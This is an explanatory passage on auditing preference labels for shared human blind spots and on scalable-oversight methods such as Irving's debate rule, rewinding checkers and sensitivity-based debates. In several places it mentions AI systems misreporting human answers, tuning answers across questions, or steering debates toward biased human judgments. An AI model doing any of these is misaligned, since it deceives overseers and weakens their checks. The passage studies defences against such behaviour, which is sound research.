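If 1% of labels fall in a blind spot and the checkers recognise every such error, q is 0.01, and about 300 random re-checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table shows how the number of re-checks needed changes with the checkers' ability and with how the developer picks labels to re-check.

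| Labels to re-check | Share of errors that checkers recognise | q | Re-checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | All | 1% | 299 |
| Random sample | One in five | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Random sample | None | 0 | No number is enough |
| Flagged by a differently trained model | All | 8% | 36 |
| Flagged by a differently trained model | One in five | 1.6% | 186 |

The last two rows apply if a model flags 10% of the labels and these contain 80% of the blind-spot errors. Of 10,000 labels, 100 are blind-spot errors. The model flags 1,000 labels, including 80 of these errors, so 8% of the flagged labels are blind-spot errors. If a careful re-check takes two hours per label, the audit takes 72 hours with the model and about 600 without it.

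Suspecting a particular subject can save even more work. Suppose 2% of the labels concern dizziness, and half of those are wrong. The wrong labels still make up 1% of all labels, but a developer who already suspects dizziness needs to re-check only five labels on that subject. Doctors searched for blocked arteries in the same way, guided by their suspicions.

One error is not enough to reveal a blind spot. If raters also make random errors on 10% of labels, 300 re-checks will turn up about 30 of those and perhaps three from the blind spot, with nothing to show that the three belong together. A developer needs about 910 random re-checks, or 112 re-checks of flagged labels, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of the blind spot. Even then, someone has to group the errors by subject or type and notice that one group is too large to be due to chance.

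A clean result also doesn't rule out shared errors. If 300 random re-checks find nothing, the developer can be fairly confident that *errors the checkers recognise* affect less than about 1% of labels. If the checkers recognise only a fifth of blind-spot errors, as many as 5% of labels could still be wrong. If they share the blind spot fully, the re-checks can't show how many labels it affects.

The developer can estimate what share of errors the checkers recognise by giving them planted errors. If they find 10 of 50, the estimate is 20%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 10 to 34%, so the number of re-checks needed could range from roughly 900 to 3,000. Somebody had to know about an error to plant it, so checkers will probably do worse on errors that nobody has described.

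### Choosing a model to flag labels

A reward model trained on the labels is a poor tool for finding their shared errors, because it learns the same blind spot. It mainly flags labels that conflict with the general pattern, and most of those are random errors.

Suppose such a model flags 10% of the labels, but these contain only 2% of the blind-spot errors. A flagged label then has a 0.2% chance of being a blind-spot error, so even perfect checkers need about 1,500 re-checks, five times as many as they would need with a random sample and without the model.

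The same problem can arise indirectly if a separate chatbot has never seen the labels but has learned from a reward model trained on them. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents trained with the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. A model from another company avoids that connection but can still share mistakes that come from similar training text. Another option is the developer's own model from before preference training, which has not learned from the raters' choices but can also repeat mistakes in its training text.

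Whichever model the developer uses, the flagged labels alone can't show how many errors it missed. In the example, the unflagged 90% of labels contain the remaining 20% of errors, so about 0.22% of unflagged labels are wrong. The developer would have to re-check about 1,350 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Re-checking a small random sample of unflagged labels is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a model that misses most of the errors.

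### Errors that no audit finds

Some mistakes survive because nobody has an independent way to check them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, although they had little evidence for it. It took Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory to make physicists abandon the idea. Someone auditing physics answers in 1880 would have asked other physicists, most of whom would have agreed that the aether existed.

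Developers can improve the conditions in which people judge. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training judges, having AI agents flag their important decisions, and structured deliberation among experts. They expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgment has limits that better procedures don't remove.

Another approach is to accept that unknown errors exist and try to stop them from determining the result. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to do this in AI debates.

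Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018. The debaters start with a question too complicated for a person to judge and keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a point that a person can decide. Buhl and colleagues reported that, in experiments, debate had helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

In theory, a debate is a shortcut for the much longer procedure of examining every argument and counterargument and asking human judges about each disputed point. If people are systematically wrong about some of those points, the full procedure can give a wrong answer, and even a perfectly honest debate will reproduce it.

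Irving's rule is for a debate in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false.

1. Bob chooses a test that marks some questions as ones on which human answers can't be trusted.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. Bob's test may mark only a limited share of questions, such as 1%.

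Suppose Alice's argument rests on nine human answers, all in her favour, each to a different kind of question that makes up 0.3% of all questions. Bob can mark up to 1% of questions, so he can mark three kinds and replace three answers. Alice then loses if her argument needs all nine answers, but wins if any five are enough, because she still has six. With unlimited thinking power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any 1% of questions.

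Suppose Alice's claim is false and seems true only because people share a blind spot. If the blind spot covers no more than 1% of questions, Bob can mark the questions in it and substitute the right answers. He only needs to know which answers Alice needs to support her claim, not which ones are wrong, and the developer never has to locate the blind spot.

The disadvantage is that Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Alice will therefore lose some debates in which she is right, so her victories are better evidence than her defeats. The rule doesn't contradict the earlier proof that labels can't reveal a shared error, because it adds the assumption that human errors are confined to a small share of questions.

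### Which questions count towards the limit

A 1% limit means little unless we know which set of questions it covers. Irving considers both the questions people normally receive and those they receive in debates once the debaters have learned to play well. These can be very different, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet.

Suppose people are usually wrong about dizziness. Only 0.5% of ordinary questions concern it, but in debates about dizzy patients, 60% of the questions that reach a person do. If the limit is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can mark every question about dizziness and replace up to 60% of the human answers in these debates. The blind spot then can't help false claims succeed, but Alice will also struggle to prove true ones. If the limit is 1% of the questions in these debates, Bob can replace only a small part of the wrong answers,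 and false claims can get through.

The developer can run the trained debaters to see which questions come up in debates, but the range of ordinary questions may be harder to establish. Irving stresses that in both cases the developer is still assuming people are wrong on no more than the chosen share of questions. A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the answers in a debate reliable.

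Bob's test also has to cover every question that might come up, so it is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debate's main question is known. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a question is marked. They then restore the saved copy, so that Cliff can't remember earlier questions or change the test to suit the debate. The developer samples questions from the chosen range and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many. The developer doesn't need the true answers for this check, because it measures only how often Cliff marks a question.

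Cliff would have to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building the strategy as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this when questions overlap across branches of the argument. It is also unclear how much protection remains when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

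### Choosing the limit without true answers

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asks how anyone could choose the limit. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no true answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving replies that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more resources, such as larger teams, more expertise and more time. If the developer also knows the range of questions, it can estimate the error rate roughly by comparing ordinary answers with these better ones. Otherwise, the developer can raise the limit until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits this second option "isn't amazing", but expects developers will have to set several safety limits this way.

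The first reply works only for errors that the better-resourced team can detect. If the team correctly overturns 2% of the ordinary answers, the limit should be at least 2%. That figure omits errors the team shares with ordinary judges, so the comparison can show that a limit is too low but not that it is high enough. The second reply gives the largest limit the developer can tolerate, and a blind spot may be larger than that.

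Dai also doubts that many useful arguments could survive the rule. Dai's example is an imaginary oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to a debate about one program are a tiny share of those one could ask about all programs, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply doesn't address this. The objection is strongest when the limit is measured over a wide range of ordinary questions and the debate is narrow. Measuring it over the debate's own questions would stop Bob from doing this, but people may make many more errors on those questions.

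Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objects that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push all their mistakes in one direction. A developer could use these patterns to identify suspect answers, but only for causes that someone has recorded.

### Later theory

Researchers have since found more efficient ways to check arguments that can tolerate some wrong answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider procedures whose result stays the same when any small share of the human answers changes. This share is of the questions the procedure itself asks, so nobody has to define an ordinary question. Their method needs only one AI system, which reports the result and proves it to a checker. The method doesn't assume the system is honest.

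If changing up to 1% of the answers can't change the result, an AI system that reports a false result must have misreported more than 1% of the human answers. About 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one misreported answer, by the same arithmetic as in the audit. The full method also has to confirm that the AI system is reporting answers to the right questions, and most of its mathematics is for this.

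In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the checking more efficient by restoring the AI system to a saved state between questions, much as Irving does with Cliff. The system then can't adjust its answer to one question to fit its answers to others, unless it can store notes that survive the reset. The number of human answers needed is inversely proportional to the tolerated share. In a trial on procedures with up to 67 million questions, the checker typically needed only about 76 answers. An image classifier supplied those answers, so the trial tested the method's efficiency, not the quality of human judgment.

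These methods can catch an AI system that misreports what people would say. If people themselves are wrong, their wrong answers will pass a spot check. The result will still be right if people are wrong on a smaller share of the procedure's questions than it can tolerate. Chen and colleagues suggest making a procedure more tolerant by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random errors but not errors that people share.

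*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to debates between Alice and Bob. In this version, Bob can't overwrite answers, but he wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. If Alice reports that 66 do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one if he checks one at random, and about a 96% chance with eleven such checks. If Alice reports that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one changes the verdict. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rule lets him reject the argument as too sensitive.

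This restriction also limits the damage from human errors. If judges wrongly accept 16 of the 66 papers, 50 sound ones remain and the verdict is still correct. But the restriction doesn't help when the papers share a mistake. In 1880, a count of physics papers would probably have supported the aether by a majority so large that the argument looked very stable.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for problems they can handle, no method can do substantially better if it uses people's answers without any information about how people reach them. They conclude that further progress requires more assumptions about human judgment.

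*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most of this theory defines the correct answer as the one humans give. The paper instead treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers have to supply upper limits for both rates in each application, so they again need cases with known answers.

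Other researchers want to predict where people will go wrong. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on an internet forum, would add a third AI system to the debate to flag points likely to exploit human biases. This system could learn to recognise biases that psychologists have documented, but it would need another source of information to recognise new ones. AISI, citing Irving's post, lists as an open problem whether one of the debaters could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.
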